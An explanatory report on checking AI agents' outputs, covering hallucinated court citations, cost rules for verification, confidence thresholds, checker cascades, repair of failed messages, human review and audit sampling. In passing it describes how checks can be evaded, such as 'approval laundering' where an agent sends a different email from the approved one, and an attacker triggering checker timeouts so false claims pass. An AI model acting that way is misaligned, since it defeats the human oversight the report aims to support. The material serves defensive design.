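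The count misses every fake citation that nobody noticed, because the database generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*). Charlotin has also found that such cases decreased worldwide in 2026, and credits greater awareness and better models (Henderson, 2026, *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*), so a growing total doesn't mean that the problem is getting worse.

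Specialist legal research tools can still hallucinate, even when they retrieve real documents. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such tools.

In December 2025, the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court in Denver, ruled on *Moore v. City of Del City*, an appeal by a plaintiff who had no lawyer. The plaintiff's brief cited eleven decisions that didn't exist and misrepresented others that did, according to Casemine's *Regulating Generative AI in Appellate Practice*. A search for the case names would have caught the eleven, but finding the rest required reading the real decisions. The court rejected the appeal on ordinary legal grounds and, in the alternative, as a sanction. In February 2026, it dealt with AI-generated falsehoods for what Colorado Politics (2026) describes as apparently the second time, in a case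 against Frontier Airlines.

In September the court proposed a rule for filings prepared with AI. InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов'язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026) reports that filers would have to certify that a person had checked whether the cited authorities exist, whether the quotations are correct, and whether the references and legal analysis are sound. These requirements cover all three tests. The court has since adopted a rule, posted on 20 November, that applies from the start of 2027. According to Henderson, it requires lawyers and people without a lawyer to certify that a person has verified every cited authority and quotation. The court can strike a filing that breaks the rule, treat the affected argument as waived, decide the appeal against the filer or impose a fine.

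Other courts' rules are less specific about whether a cited case must support the claim. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* requires filers to certify that their citations refer to "actual non-fictitious cases" and that a person has reviewed any AI-drafted text for accuracy. Another court rule, which the UNC Law Library quotes, requires that authorities "exist and are accurately cited". A lawyer could read that wording as covering only whether the case exists and the citation details are correct. Under that reading, a real case with the right name, date and page number would pass even if it held the opposite of what the brief claims.

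## When a claim is worth verifying

It is worth having a person verify every citation in a court filing, because citing an invented case can lose an appeal. Most sentences in a supplier's emails could do far less harm, and checking all of them might cost more than the errors would.

### The cost rule

Let *p* be the chance that a claim is wrong and *L* the loss if the supplier sends it anyway. A check costs *c* and has a detection rate *d* and a false positive rate *f*. Each false alarm costs *k*. Without a check, the expected loss is *pL*. With one, it is

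*c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*fk*.

The first term is the price of the check, the second is the loss from wrong claims that it misses, and the third is the cost of false alarms. Checking is therefore worthwhile when

*pLd* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*fk*.

Suppose 2% of the supplier's claims are wrong, a check costs £0.01 and a false alarm costs £1 in staff time. Suppose also that the checker has *d* = 0.77 and *f* = 0.18, roughly GauntletScore's averages on LLM-AggreFact.

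| Claim | Loss if wrong | Loss the check prevents | Cost of checking | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long double charges are refundable | £200 | £3.08 | £0.19 | Verify |
| Which page of the bill lists the charge | £2 | £0.03 | £0.19 | Send unchecked |

The break-even loss is about £12. Nearly all of the £0.19 comes from false alarms, so a free checker with the same error rates would lower the break-even only to about £11.50. The cost of handling each flag matters much more. If the agent rewrites the flagged sentence for £0.05 instead of a person reading it, the break-even falls to about £1.20, and even the page number is worth checking.

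Rewriting an answer can introduce errors. *BudgetVerify* (2026) describes a system that assigns financial answers to low, medium or high levels of verification. Its results suggest that always using the strongest level can waste computing time or change correct answers.

The rule also assumes that correcting a real error adds no loss. If it adds as much as a false alarm does, *L* − *k* replaces *L* on the left side, which matters only when *L* is small.

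The same calculation can be used to choose between checkers. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compares two models on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact. Jev, a decision model, caught 77% of the unsupported claims and, by the published totals, wrongly flagged 18% of the supported ones. GPT-6 Astra, a general model, caught 86% but wrongly flagged 27%. Jev cost about $0.05 per 1,000 claims and Astra $8.93. With the supplier's figures, Astra is the better choice only if a wrong claim would cost more than about £50, mainly because of its extra false alarms.

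### Triggers for verification

A program can look for features that tend to raise *p*, *L* or both, because nobody can estimate the two separately for every sentence.

| Trigger | Why it matters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Money, law, health or safety | A mistake can be expensive or dangerous | "You can safely replace the fuse yourself" |
| A named person | A false statement can damage someone's reputation | "Your neighbour Mr Hall reported the fault" |
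| A number or date | One wrong digit makes the claim false, and it still looks plausible | "12 months" |
| A fact that changes | The agent may have an old version | "Your standing charge is 52p a day" |
| No source in the agent's record | The agent may be relying on memory | A refund limit that it never looked up |
| A message that nobody can recall | A correction may arrive after the customer has acted | A text message giving a payment deadline |

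Claims about named people need particular care because they can be false even when the people and events they mention are real. Hobbs and Hinson describe an AI-drafted message that credited an attorney with an appeal-court decision. The attorney had written about the case but never litigated it. A search for the attorney and the case together would have found pages mentioning both, so a checker has to verify how the two are connected.

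A program can find numbers, currency signs and many names by pattern matching or with a named-entity model, and it can compare each claim with the agent's saved tool results. Recognising a safety claim may require a classifier. The supplier shouldn't let the agent choose which claims to check, since an agent that is confidently wrong about the 12 months has no reason to request a check.

A trigger is a reason to check a claim, not to block it. In *AgenticFinBench*, many of the claims without a source in the agent's record were correct. The supplier can record how often each trigger catches a real error, then drop the ones that rarely do.

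### When a lookup or a template is enough

Some claims don't need a claim checker because code can check them. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) divides each rule for an agent into conditions that code can settle and conditions that need a model. Code takes microseconds, while a model takes seconds and uses tokens. Assuming again that 2% of claims are wrong, the cost rule favors running a lookup that costs a hundredth of a penny and never errs whenever a wrong claim would cost more than half a penny.

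According to the paper, using a model where code would do wastes one call at a time, but using code for a condition it can't settle is more dangerous because it silently misses the same violation every time. For example, if the program tested the refund limit by searching the supplier's policies for "12 months", it would find the phrase in the business policy and pass the email.

Citations also vary in how much checking they need. Kim and colleagues note that one lookup can expose a made-up DOI, while a future publication date needs no lookup. Only entries that simple rules can't settle need a model, which is how their bibliography checker works.

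A template can remove the need to verify a sentence in each email. For example, staff check the sentence "Household customers can claim back a double charge for six months" once, when the policy changes, and the program inserts it unchanged. The remaining risk is choosing the wrong template, which can be checked against the account record because it shows whether the customer is a household or a business.

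### Two thresholds

The cost rule above uses the same *p* for every claim of a given kind. A checker that returns a probability gives a separate estimate for each claim, and the supplier can use that estimate to decide whether to run a second, stronger check.

*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) analyses when to rely on a weak check and when to use a strong one, such as review by a person. The weak check gives each output a score between 0 and 1. The system accepts outputs above an upper threshold, rejects those below a lower one, and sends the rest to the strong check.

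They prove that a policy of this form is optimal if the score is calibrated, which means that 90% of the outputs scoring 0.9 are correct, and likewise for every other score. The argument is easiest to follow in money. Let *C* be the price of the strong check, which the analysis treats as always right, and *B* the cost of blocking a correct claim. At score *w*, the three options cost, on average:

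- sending the claim: (1 − *w*)*L*
- blocking it: *wB*
- using the strong check: *C*

As the score rises, the expected loss from sending falls, the expected loss from blocking rises, and the expected loss from the strong check stays the same. The strong check has the lowest expected loss only when the score is between *C*/*B* and 1 − *C*/*L*.

Bouchard notes in *Is Escalation Worth It?* that most existing methods treat such thresholds as settings to be found by experiment, but the formulas give the supplier a starting point. If a person's check costs £3, blocking a correct claim costs £10 and a wrong refund limit costs £200, the thresholds are 0.30 and 0.985. A claim scoring 0.9 therefore goes to a person even though it is probably right. For a detail worth £2, a £3 check costs more than it could save, whatever the score.

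Real scores are often poorly calibrated. Do Rosario and Atef found that the evidence supported 29% of the claims that Jev scored at about 0.05. Blocking such a claim would cost the supplier £2.90 on average, not the 50p that the score implies.

If 98% of claims are correct, a checker that scores every claim 0.98 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help distinguish correct claims from incorrect ones. A useful checker gives calibrated scores that are often close to 0 or 1.

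#### A guarantee without calibration

Kiyani and colleagues also give an algorithm that works without a calibrated score. The operator sets a target for the share of wrong outputs that the system accepts and another for the share of correct outputs that it rejects. The algorithm then adjusts the thresholds:

1. Every uncertain output goes to the strong check, along with a small random sample of the confident ones.
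2. If the strong check finds a wrong output that scored above the upper threshold, the threshold rises.
3. If it finds a wrong output that scored below the upper threshold, the threshold falls slightly.
4. The lower threshold moves in a similar way when the strong check finds correct outputs.

The algorithm needs random spot checks to detect confident mistakes. Each spot check represents many unchecked outputs, so it moves the threshold further.

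With high probability, each error rate stays below its target plus a margin, whatever the inputs and however poor the cheap check. For wrong acceptances, the largest part of the margin is usually

√(2 ln(4/*δ*) / (*Nq*)),

where *N* is the number of wrong outputs so far, *q* is the lowest spot-check rate and *δ* is the permitted chance that the guarantee fails.

This guarantee is weak when errors are rare. Suppose 2% of the supplier's claims are wrong, the system spot-checks 5% of the confident ones, and *δ* is 0.05. After 10,000 claims, this part of the margin alone is 94 percentage points, so the guarantee is useless. After a million claims, it is still about nine points. The guarantee also covers only the average over all claims, so the system could meet its overall target while missing most errors in claims about refund limits.

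The algorithm did better in tests than this bound suggests, with both error rates settling near their 15% targets. On small Sudoku puzzles, checking every step with the strong check solved 44.2% of puzzles and took an average of 5.32 strong checks per puzzle. The algorithm solved 43.1% with an average of 2.87, and the weak check alone solved 33.6%. On the hardest maths problems, where the weak check's scores were less decisive, cutting strong checks from 2.8 to 2 per problem lowered accuracy from 63.5% to 60%. The guarantee and these figures assume that the strong check is always right, but a person or model doing the check would sometimes be wrong.

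### Routing among several checkers

The best cheap checker may depend on the kind of claim. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) extends the two-threshold method to several cheap checkers, each with its own thresholds. For each answer, the program picks one checker at random, favouring those that have recently been cheap and accurate.

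With two small models as checkers on maths, logic and trivia questions, the method was more accurate and cheaper than either checker alone on all four datasets. It also kept wrong acceptances below the 20% target, while the single-checker versions accepted between 26% and 84% of wrong answers. These overshoots are consistent with the earlier guarantee, because each test had only 200 to 600 problems and the margin is wide at that size.

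Routing may not explain all of the improvement. The new method also used the share of the generator's other answers that agreed with the one under review, which the single-checker versions apparently did not. On one maths dataset, the small models gave even wrong answers an average score of about 0.83, so this extra signal may account for much of the gain. For two of the datasets, GPT-4o judged which answers were correct, and it can also be wrong.

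In *ROUTEAUDIT*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether routing beats using the same checker every time. They used up to three checks on answers to school maths problems. In three of four set-ups, one check chosen in advance was as accurate as all the checks together and cut the number of calls by half or two thirds. They then trained 480 routers of six types, and none beat the best fixed choice at the study's main price.

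The checks made many of the same mistakes, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.88 for the pairs the study measured. All the checks examined the same answers, and two used the same model. A second check adds little when it tends to repeat the first one's mistakes. However, the study had only about a 44% chance of detecting a true gain of three percentage points, so it doesn't rule out useful gains from routing. Suppliers considering a router should first compare it with their best single checker.

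### Where a cascade's savings come from

A cascade uses a cheap checker first and escalates some claims to a more expensive one. Do Rosario and Atef simulated a cascade from the verdicts of Jev and Astra, keeping Jev's verdict when Jev's confidence was high and using Astra's otherwise. As a control, they also escalated a similar share of claims at random.

| Method | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported claims passed | Cost per 1,000 claims |
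|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 73.3% | 23.2% | $0.05 |
| Astra alone | 73.8% | 14.1% | $8.93 |
| Cascade, escalating 29.9% by confidence | 74.1% | 19.2% | $2.92 |
| Cascade, escalating 30.9% at random | 73.4% | Not reported | $2.81 |

The cascade cut the bill by two thirds because it sent Astra fewer claims. Random escalation cut it by as much, so the saving didn't depend on using confidence to choose the claims. Confidence beat random choice at all six escalation rates tested, by 0.65 to 2.51 points, but the differences in accuracy are all within the margin of error, and the sample was too small to establish a real advantage.

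The signal is weak because Jev's confidence only moderately predicts its mistakes. Given one correct verdict and one wrong one, Jev is more confident in the correct one about 72% of the time. A perfect router, escalating only the claims Jev got wrong, would have reached 82.9% with fewer escalations.

The best threshold was also unstable. When the researchers chose it repeatedly on different parts of the data, the two most common choices escalated 17% and 65% of claims. Their company, CustomGPT.ai, sells claim verification, but the results give the method little support.

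The cascade passed five percentage points more of the unsupported claims than Astra alone did, a difference that was borderline significant after correcting for the number of tests. If 2% of claims about the supplier's £200 refund terms are wrong, the cascade would pass about one more wrong claim per 1,000 sent, losing £200 to save $6. Astra alone would raise more false alarms, which would offset perhaps £80 of that loss. A cascade makes more sense for the many claims with a modest *L* than for the few with a high *L*.

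#### Confident mistakes

Uncertainty is an especially poor guide to what needs checking when several agents rely on the same bad source. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni and Kurni, 2026) calculates the effect for nine agents voting on a yes-or-no question. Each agent is normally wrong 20% of the time, but in 10% of cases a shared fault makes most of them wrong. A checker with a 2% error rate can review about a quarter of the votes. The table shows the share of final verdicts that are wrong.

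| Agents' error rate during a shared fault | Check the closest votes | Check at random | Check where the expected gain is highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7.9% | 9.1% | 7.9% |
| 90% | 10.0% | 9.4% | 6.7% |

In the second row, 24% of unanimous verdicts are wrong before checking, so the best policy checks those first. Among votes with the same margin, the expected gain from a check is the majority's error rate minus the checker's. This is the cost rule measured in errors instead of money.

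These results come from a mathematical model, but the supplier could have the same problem. If an outdated policy is still in its search index, three agents that read it will all agree on 12 months. The program should therefore record which source each agent used and count agreement as extra evidence only if the sources differ.

### Automatic decisions on company filings

In *VERA-8B*, Liu and Chen (2026) built a system that reads US company filings for signs of audit risk, such as weak internal controls. The system must quote the filing for every risk it reports. A program decides automatically only if the model's score is clear enough and the output passes fixed checks, including a check that the quotation appears in the filing. All other filings go to a person.

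| Decision | Filings | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic: risk found | 76 | 5 |
| Automatic: no risk found | 182 | 0 |
| Sent to a person | 52 | – |

The system handled 258 of 310 filings (83.2%) automatically, with an error rate of 1.94%. Its "no risk" decisions were all correct. The five errors were all among the 76 filings where it reported a risk, an error rate of 6.6% for that group. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 15%. If people had also handled those 76 filings, the system would still have automated 59% of the total, with no errors in this test.

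The five errors occurred even though every automatic finding of risk had passed the evidence check. A real quotation can still come from boilerplate or describe a problem the company has since fixed. The reference labels also depend on the researchers' own rulebook, so an auditor's judgement may give a different error rate.

To certify the system, Liu and Chen set a separate test that required a statistical upper limit on false approvals. The system didn't pass, so they didn't certify it. They had only 99 filings for calibration, and even 99 correct decisions would show only that the error rate is probably below 3%. A good result on a few hundred cases can justify a trial, but it can't guarantee a very low error rate.

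### How well *p* and *L* are known

An organisation's estimate of *p* can be badly wrong if it relies on its checker's own results. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, had a small model solve maths problems and a larger one check the answers without the answer key. They also retrained the small model on the checker's corrections, which made it worse. The error rate measured through the checker stayed near 3% throughout, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%.

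They also found that *d* depends on which model makes the mistakes. The same checker missed 12% of errors from a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 55% from one with 14 billion, probably because the stronger model's errors were harder to spot. If the supplier upgrades its agent, both *p* and *d* may fall. In another test, a stronger checker missed only about 5% of errors, but it rejected 46% of answers when 39% were wrong, so some of the answers it rejected were correct.

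Correcting for the checker's known error rates doesn't solve the problem. If it flags a share *r* of all claims, then

*p* = (*r* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*).

With the supplier's figures, the checker flags 19.2% of claims, which gives a *p* of 2%. But few organisations know their false positive rate, *f*, to within a percentage point, and the same share of flagged claims would give a *p* of 3.6% if *f* were 17% instead of 18%, or 0.3% if it were 19%.

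The supplier therefore needs people to label a random sample of claims, including ones that the checker passed. If they find six errors in 300 claims, the true error rate is probably between 0.9% and 4.3%. The break-even loss is then between about £5.50 and £27.

The rule can still settle clear cases. With the other figures unchanged, the £200 refund term is worth checking if more than 0.12% of such claims are wrong, and the £2 detail only if more than 11% are. Better estimates matter mainly for claims between these extremes.

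*L* is harder to measure because expensive mistakes are rare and the cost depends on what the reader does. Most customers who read "12 months" will have no older double charge to claim. But one may rely on that figure and take the supplier to a tribunal, as Moffatt did with Air Canada. Besides paying the award, the supplier spends time on the case and may lose other customers.

Errors also tend to come in groups. An agent that has read an outdated policy may repeat the same wrong limit to every customer who asks, so an average *p* of 2% can mean months without an error and then hundreds in a day. The supplier can verify every claim about a policy for the first few days after it changes, even if the average error rate wouldn't justify the cost.

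## What happens to an output that fails a check

The supplier's email contains an API key, promises a phone call that nobody has arranged, misstates the refund limit and lacks a notice that an AI wrote it. Blocking the email is one of several options for the supplier's program. It would keep these faults from the customer, but the customer would then hear nothing about the £84.

| Response | When it fits | Main risk |
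|---|---|---|
| Block: send nothing | No version should go out, for example because the recipient is wrong | The customer gets no answer |
| Redact: delete or mask the faulty part | The rest makes sense without it | The cut changes the meaning of what remains |
| Rewrite: change only the faulty part | The correct wording is known | The new wording has a new fault |
| Regenerate: have the agent write a new message | Faults run through the whole text | The agent repeats the mistake, or repeats a tool call |
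| Send with a qualification | The evidence is insufficient, and an uncertain answer is still useful | The customer ignores the qualification |
| Pass to a person | The decision takes judgement or authority | Delay, and a queue too long to read carefully |

These are the best responses to the email's faults:

| Part of the email | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The log line with the API key | Redact the whole line | The customer needs none of it, and masking only the key would still reveal an internal address |
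| "A colleague will call you tomorrow" | Redact the sentence | The agent created no ticket, and the refund settles the complaint |
| "We have issued your refund of £84" | Hold the email until the payment system replies | The sentence is true only if the refund succeeds |
| "refundable for 12 months" | Rewrite it from the household policy | The policy gives the correct limit |
| The missing AI notice | Insert the template | The supplier has already approved the wording |

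If the customer had asked for a call, the agent should create a ticket and keep the promise. Staff should also replace the leaked key, even though the email never went out, because the key has been in a log and in the agent's context.

Adding a qualification would not fix the refund limit. "Double charges are usually refundable for 12 months, but please check our terms" is still false, and Air Canada could not defend itself by saying that the correct policy was a click away. Qualifications suit claims that the evidence doesn't settle. For example, the agent could write "We don't know when your bank will show the money".

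Once the refund has gone through, the corrected email reads:

> An AI system wrote this message. To reach a member of staff, reply STAFF.
>
> We are sorry about the double charge. We have issued your refund of £84. Household customers can claim back a double charge within six months of paying it.

### Why the refund comes before the email

If the program sent the email first and the payment system then rejected the refund, the customer would have a false statement in writing. If the program issued the refund first, the likely worst case would be a refund without an explanation, which the supplier could fix by sending the email later.

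If the payment system doesn't reply, the refund may still have gone through, so the program should search the ledger before trying again. It should also put a unique reference on each refund request so that the payment system can recognise and ignore a repeat.

When an agent issues a refund and then writes an email that fails a check, rerunning the whole turn may cause a second refund. The program should ask only for new email text and give the agent the result of the completed refund.

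### The order of checks

Running the fast deterministic tests first saves time and protects the key. If another company runs the claim checker, the program has to remove the key before sending the email to that company.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a similar order for approving an agent's actions. Rules that forbid an action come first and override everything else. Rules that allow low-risk actions come next, and a person decides the rest. If the allow rules came first, a rule that allows every email to a customer's registered address would let the API key through.

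The program can stop at the first failure if it will block the message, but if it will repair the message, it should finish the other checks and send the agent all the faults together. Otherwise the agent may remove the promise and resubmit the email with the refund limit still wrong. One error hid another in a similar way in the schema retry loop.

#### Checking again after a rewrite

A repair can add a new fault. An agent that corrects "12 months" might also add a new promise, such as "We will refund these automatically". In *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026), six language models judged repairs to wrong answers, and only 240 of the 300 judgments (80%) found the repair supported by the evidence. Some of the judges were probably too strict about arithmetic, so the true share may be higher. Even so, the new text should go through every check, including those the old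 text passed.

Repeated attempts also give a fault more chances to get through. Suppose the agent has read an outdated policy and writes "12 months" every time, and the claim checker catches this 80% of the time. If the checker's errors were independent, the chance of at least one of three attempts passing would be 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. The real figure is probably lower because a checker tends to produce the same result for similar text. The supplier should still allow only one or two rewrites, include the correct policy text in each request, and pass the email to a person if it still fails.

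#### Sending exactly what passed

Nothing should change the message after its last check. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites work on "approval laundering", in which the software carries out a different action from the one the user approved. For example, an agent could get approval for one email and then send a different one.

To prevent changes to a message between approval and sending, the program can store the approved text with its recipient, subject and attachments, and let the sending tool accept only a reference to the stored copy. Just before sending, the tool computes a fingerprint of the message and compares it with the one from the approval. Any edit, even to fix a typo, requires a new round of checks.

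### False alarms from several checks

If five independent checks each wrongly flag 2% of sound messages, together they stop 9.6% of them (1 − 0.98⁵), or about 94 of the 980 sound emails in the earlier example. To keep the combined rate at 2%, each check would need a false positive rate of about 0.4%.

The supplier can keep most of these false alarms from reaching its staff by having the agent rewrite each flagged email once and passing it to a person only if it fails again. If errors in the second check were independent of those in the first, about nine of the 94 emails would reach a person. The real number would be higher, since the rewrite may not remove whatever caused the false alarm.

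### Delays and checkers that are down

An email about a refund can wait a minute for a claim checker and often a few hours for a person to review it, but a customer in a live chat may leave after a few seconds. Once the secret scan finishes, the program can run the slower checks in parallel, so the customer waits only for the slowest one.

A placeholder message sent when an output is held back can itself make a new promise, such as "We'll get back to you within the hour." It is safer to say "We have received your message and are checking our answer," if that is true when the program sends it.

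Every checker will be unavailable at some point, and the supplier should decide in advance which messages to hold.

| Output | If a required checker is down | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refund record | Hold | The supplier may not get the money back |
| Any text the agent wrote, with the secret scanner down | Hold | Nobody can recall a leaked key |
| Email about refund policy, with the claim checker down | Hold, or send an approved template | A few hours' delay does little harm |
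| Live chat answer about a bill | Offer a member of staff, if one is available | The customer is waiting |
| Appointment reminder from a template | Send after checking the date and recipient by lookup | Staff have approved the wording, and a late reminder is useless |
| Instructions for a suspected gas leak | Send the approved emergency template at once | Delay could cost lives |

A missing verdict must never count as a pass. If the program sent an email whenever the claim checker timed out, an attacker could get a false claim through by attaching a document long enough to cause a timeout. The program must also recheck held messages before sending them, because a statement such as "You have until tomorrow to claim" may be wrong by then.

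### What a reviewer needs to see

A reviewer needs the claim, the evidence and the reason for the flag. For the refund limit, the screen could show this:

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | "Double charges are refundable for 12 months" |
| Evidence | Household policy: "You must claim back a duplicate payment within six months of making it" |
| Reason for the flag | The email gives a longer limit than the policy |

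The reviewer should also see the whole email, its recipient and the customer's original message. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which concerns legal drafting, points out that nothing in a draft indicates what is missing from it. A reviewer who sees only the supplier's email can't tell that the customer also asked about a broken meter.

Many approval screens for agents tell users little about what they are approving. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a prompt that says only "Allow this action?" leaves people essentially guessing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agent incidents and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the action's effect clear.

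#### Evidence with page references

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested a fuller display. Courts issue default judgments against people who don't respond to a lawsuit, and someone has to check that the creditor's papers meet the legal requirements. The researchers gave 66 law students 12 debt cases each. Half the students also saw an AI's verdict on each requirement, with an explanation and quotations linked to the page they came from. A program had confirmed that each quotation was in the file.

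Average accuracy rose from about 88% to 94%, and the students took 26% less time per requirement. They caught most of the AI's mistakes but accepted some that students without the AI avoided. The AI alone was about 93% accurate, so most of the gain came from following it. The students were new to the task and had up to ten minutes per case, more than court staff usually spend.

#### A clearer display can raise confidence too much

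In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the record of an agent's work that people see. The new display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant steps. Twelve people judged answers from real agent runs, using the old display for some and the new one for others. Half of the answers were wrong.

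People who found an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one. But the published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. When they missed an error, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. The new display marked a requirement as met whenever the agent assessed it as met, and its green ticks may have given people false confidence. The study was small, but the supplier should be wary of putting a tick beside a claim based only on a model's check.

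### How well people catch errors in AI drafts

The results of human review vary widely. *For the record*, a review of research on medical note-taking software, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

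The radiologists had to make a difficult judgement from an image, while the supplier's reviewer can compare "12 months" in an email with a sentence in the policy. The study's design also encouraged trust, since the first ten suggestions were always right. But programmers miss errors too, even though they can test code directly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent, and they were often highly confident even when they had missed defects that produced no visible failure.

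In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) examined 1,570 AI-drafted replies to patients at Stanford's health system, which are much like the supplier's messages. Staff used 132 of the drafts. An AI checker found an average of 0.27 errors per draft in those that staff used and 0.69 in those they discarded, so staff seem to have avoided many of the bad ones.

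Obvious faults, such as a wrong name in the greeting, were less common in the drafts that staff used. Some subtle faults were slightly more common, including failures to tell a patient to seek urgent care. That difference was 1.1 percentage points, or one or two of the 132 drafts, so it could easily be chance. The checker's labels also matched a physician's exactly on only half of a 100-message sample.

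*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial tasks. The supplier can test its own reviewers by putting emails with known faults in the queue, as long as the program can never send those emails.

### Which messages to review first

Reviewers have limited time. Court attorneys in Los Angeles spend an average of four minutes on each debt case, checking more than a dozen requirements. Worledge and colleagues' trained assistants took 14 minutes. When those assistants audited 188 cases that the court had approved, they found that 4% had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment and 10% should have ended in a smaller judgment.

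The obvious way to use limited time is to review the messages most likely to be wrong. Park and colleagues argue that the reviewer's ability to fix the error matters too. They score each answer as

review value = *r* × *c* × *h* / *q*,

where *r* is the estimated risk that the answer is wrong, *c* is how easily the available evidence allows a correction, *h* is the harm and *q* is the cost of the review.

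Suppose one of the supplier's emails has a 90% chance of being wrong, but it concerns a disputed meter reading that nobody has the evidence to settle, so *c* is 0.1. Another has a 60% chance of being wrong about the refund limit, and the policy is attached, so *c* is 1. If harm and cost are equal, the scores are 0.09 and 0.6, so the reviewer should take the refund email first.

The researchers tested this on 720 answers based on financial tables and scientific claims. They had altered half of the answers to make them wrong, and a reviewer could look at only 144 of the 720.

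| Ranking | Wrong answers reviewed | Of those, repairable | Wrong answers still uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| By risk | About 142 | About 43 | 88% |
| By review value | 144 | About 102 | 72% |

With both rankings, nearly all the reviews went to wrong answers, but ranking by review value more than doubled the number of repairs. Part of this gain comes from the test's design, because the researchers set the values of *c* by hand for each type of error and used fixed rules to classify errors as repairable or not. No people reviewed the answers. Raising the hand-set values that make up *c* by 0.2 removed the advantage.

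The new ranking also left more of the severe errors unreviewed. When the researchers weighted wrong answers by harm, the unreviewed share rose from 55% to 67%. One neglected type of error was overstating the scope of the evidence, such as writing an email that applies a rule for business customers to everyone.

The test gave no credit for blocking an answer that nobody could correct, and unreviewed answers still reached the user. The supplier doesn't have to accept either condition, because it can hold every flagged email and use review value only to decide which customers get an answer first. An email about a dangerous repair should stay blocked no matter how low its review value is.

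Reviewers also lose time on drafts that nobody needs. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) describes a New York health system whose software drafted replies to every patient message, including the 80% that staff never answered.

### Habitual approval

Reviewers may become less careful with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents, made by 400 repeat reviewers over seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in each person's earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in their latest tenth. The median time from submission to review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, perhaps because of a growing backlog.

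The agents' code may have improved, which would justify more approvals and fewer comments, but the researchers had no direct measure of its quality. They found that approval of human-written code fell in the same projects, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews with software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than from growing trust.

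Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having someone else recheck long runs of approvals, but they didn't test either measure. Telling reviewers the agent's measured error rate may also help. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had an AI reviewer check drafts containing nine figures each. When the prompt gave a tenth of the true error rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures than when it gave the true rate, and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of drafts instead of none. The experiment didn't involve people, but a person who believes the agent is almost never wrong also has little reason to look closely.

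### Logs and samples of passed messages

For each output, the supplier should record:

- the original text, every rewrite and the final version, with secrets masked
- each check's version, score, threshold and verdict, including timeouts
- the evidence used, with the version of the policy
- the response, and the reviewer's decision, reason and time taken
- the result of the refund call and the fingerprint of the text sent

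These records can show which checks cause the most false alarms and which reviewers approve everything, but not how many faults got past every check. To estimate that number, people have to read a random sample of the messages that passed, preferably mixed with flagged ones and without seeing the verdicts.

Suppose the supplier's agent writes 10,000 emails in a month. The checks flag 1,000, and reviewers confirm that 150 of those are faulty. Reviewers then read 300 of the 9,000 that passed and find three faulty ones. That is 1% of the sample, which suggests about 90 missed faulty emails among the 9,000, so the detection rate is 150 / (150 + 90), or about 63%. With only three faulty emails in the sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 89%.

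Finding no faults in the sample wouldn't prove that there are none. After *k* clean messages, Lijo gives the highest plausible fault rate, at 95% confidence, as

1 − 0.05^(1/*k*), or roughly 3/*k*.

For 300 clean emails the limit is about 1%, so the 9,000 emails could still contain around 90 faults. Halving the limit requires twice as many clean emails.

The supplier can sample risky messages more heavily, for example by reading one in ten emails about refund policy and one in 100 appointment reminders. To estimate the overall fault rate, it then has to weight each group by its real size. Reviewers will miss some faults too, so a second person should read part of the sample independently.

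Sampling can also uncover types of fault that no check covers. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for SNAP, the US food assistance programme. When the AI caught every error of the types it could detect, reviewing only the cases it flagged brought 21 jurisdictions to their error target, and adding ordinary review of unflagged cases brought the total to 27. If the supplier's sample reveals a new kind of fault, staff can add a check for it and use the faulty email as a test case.
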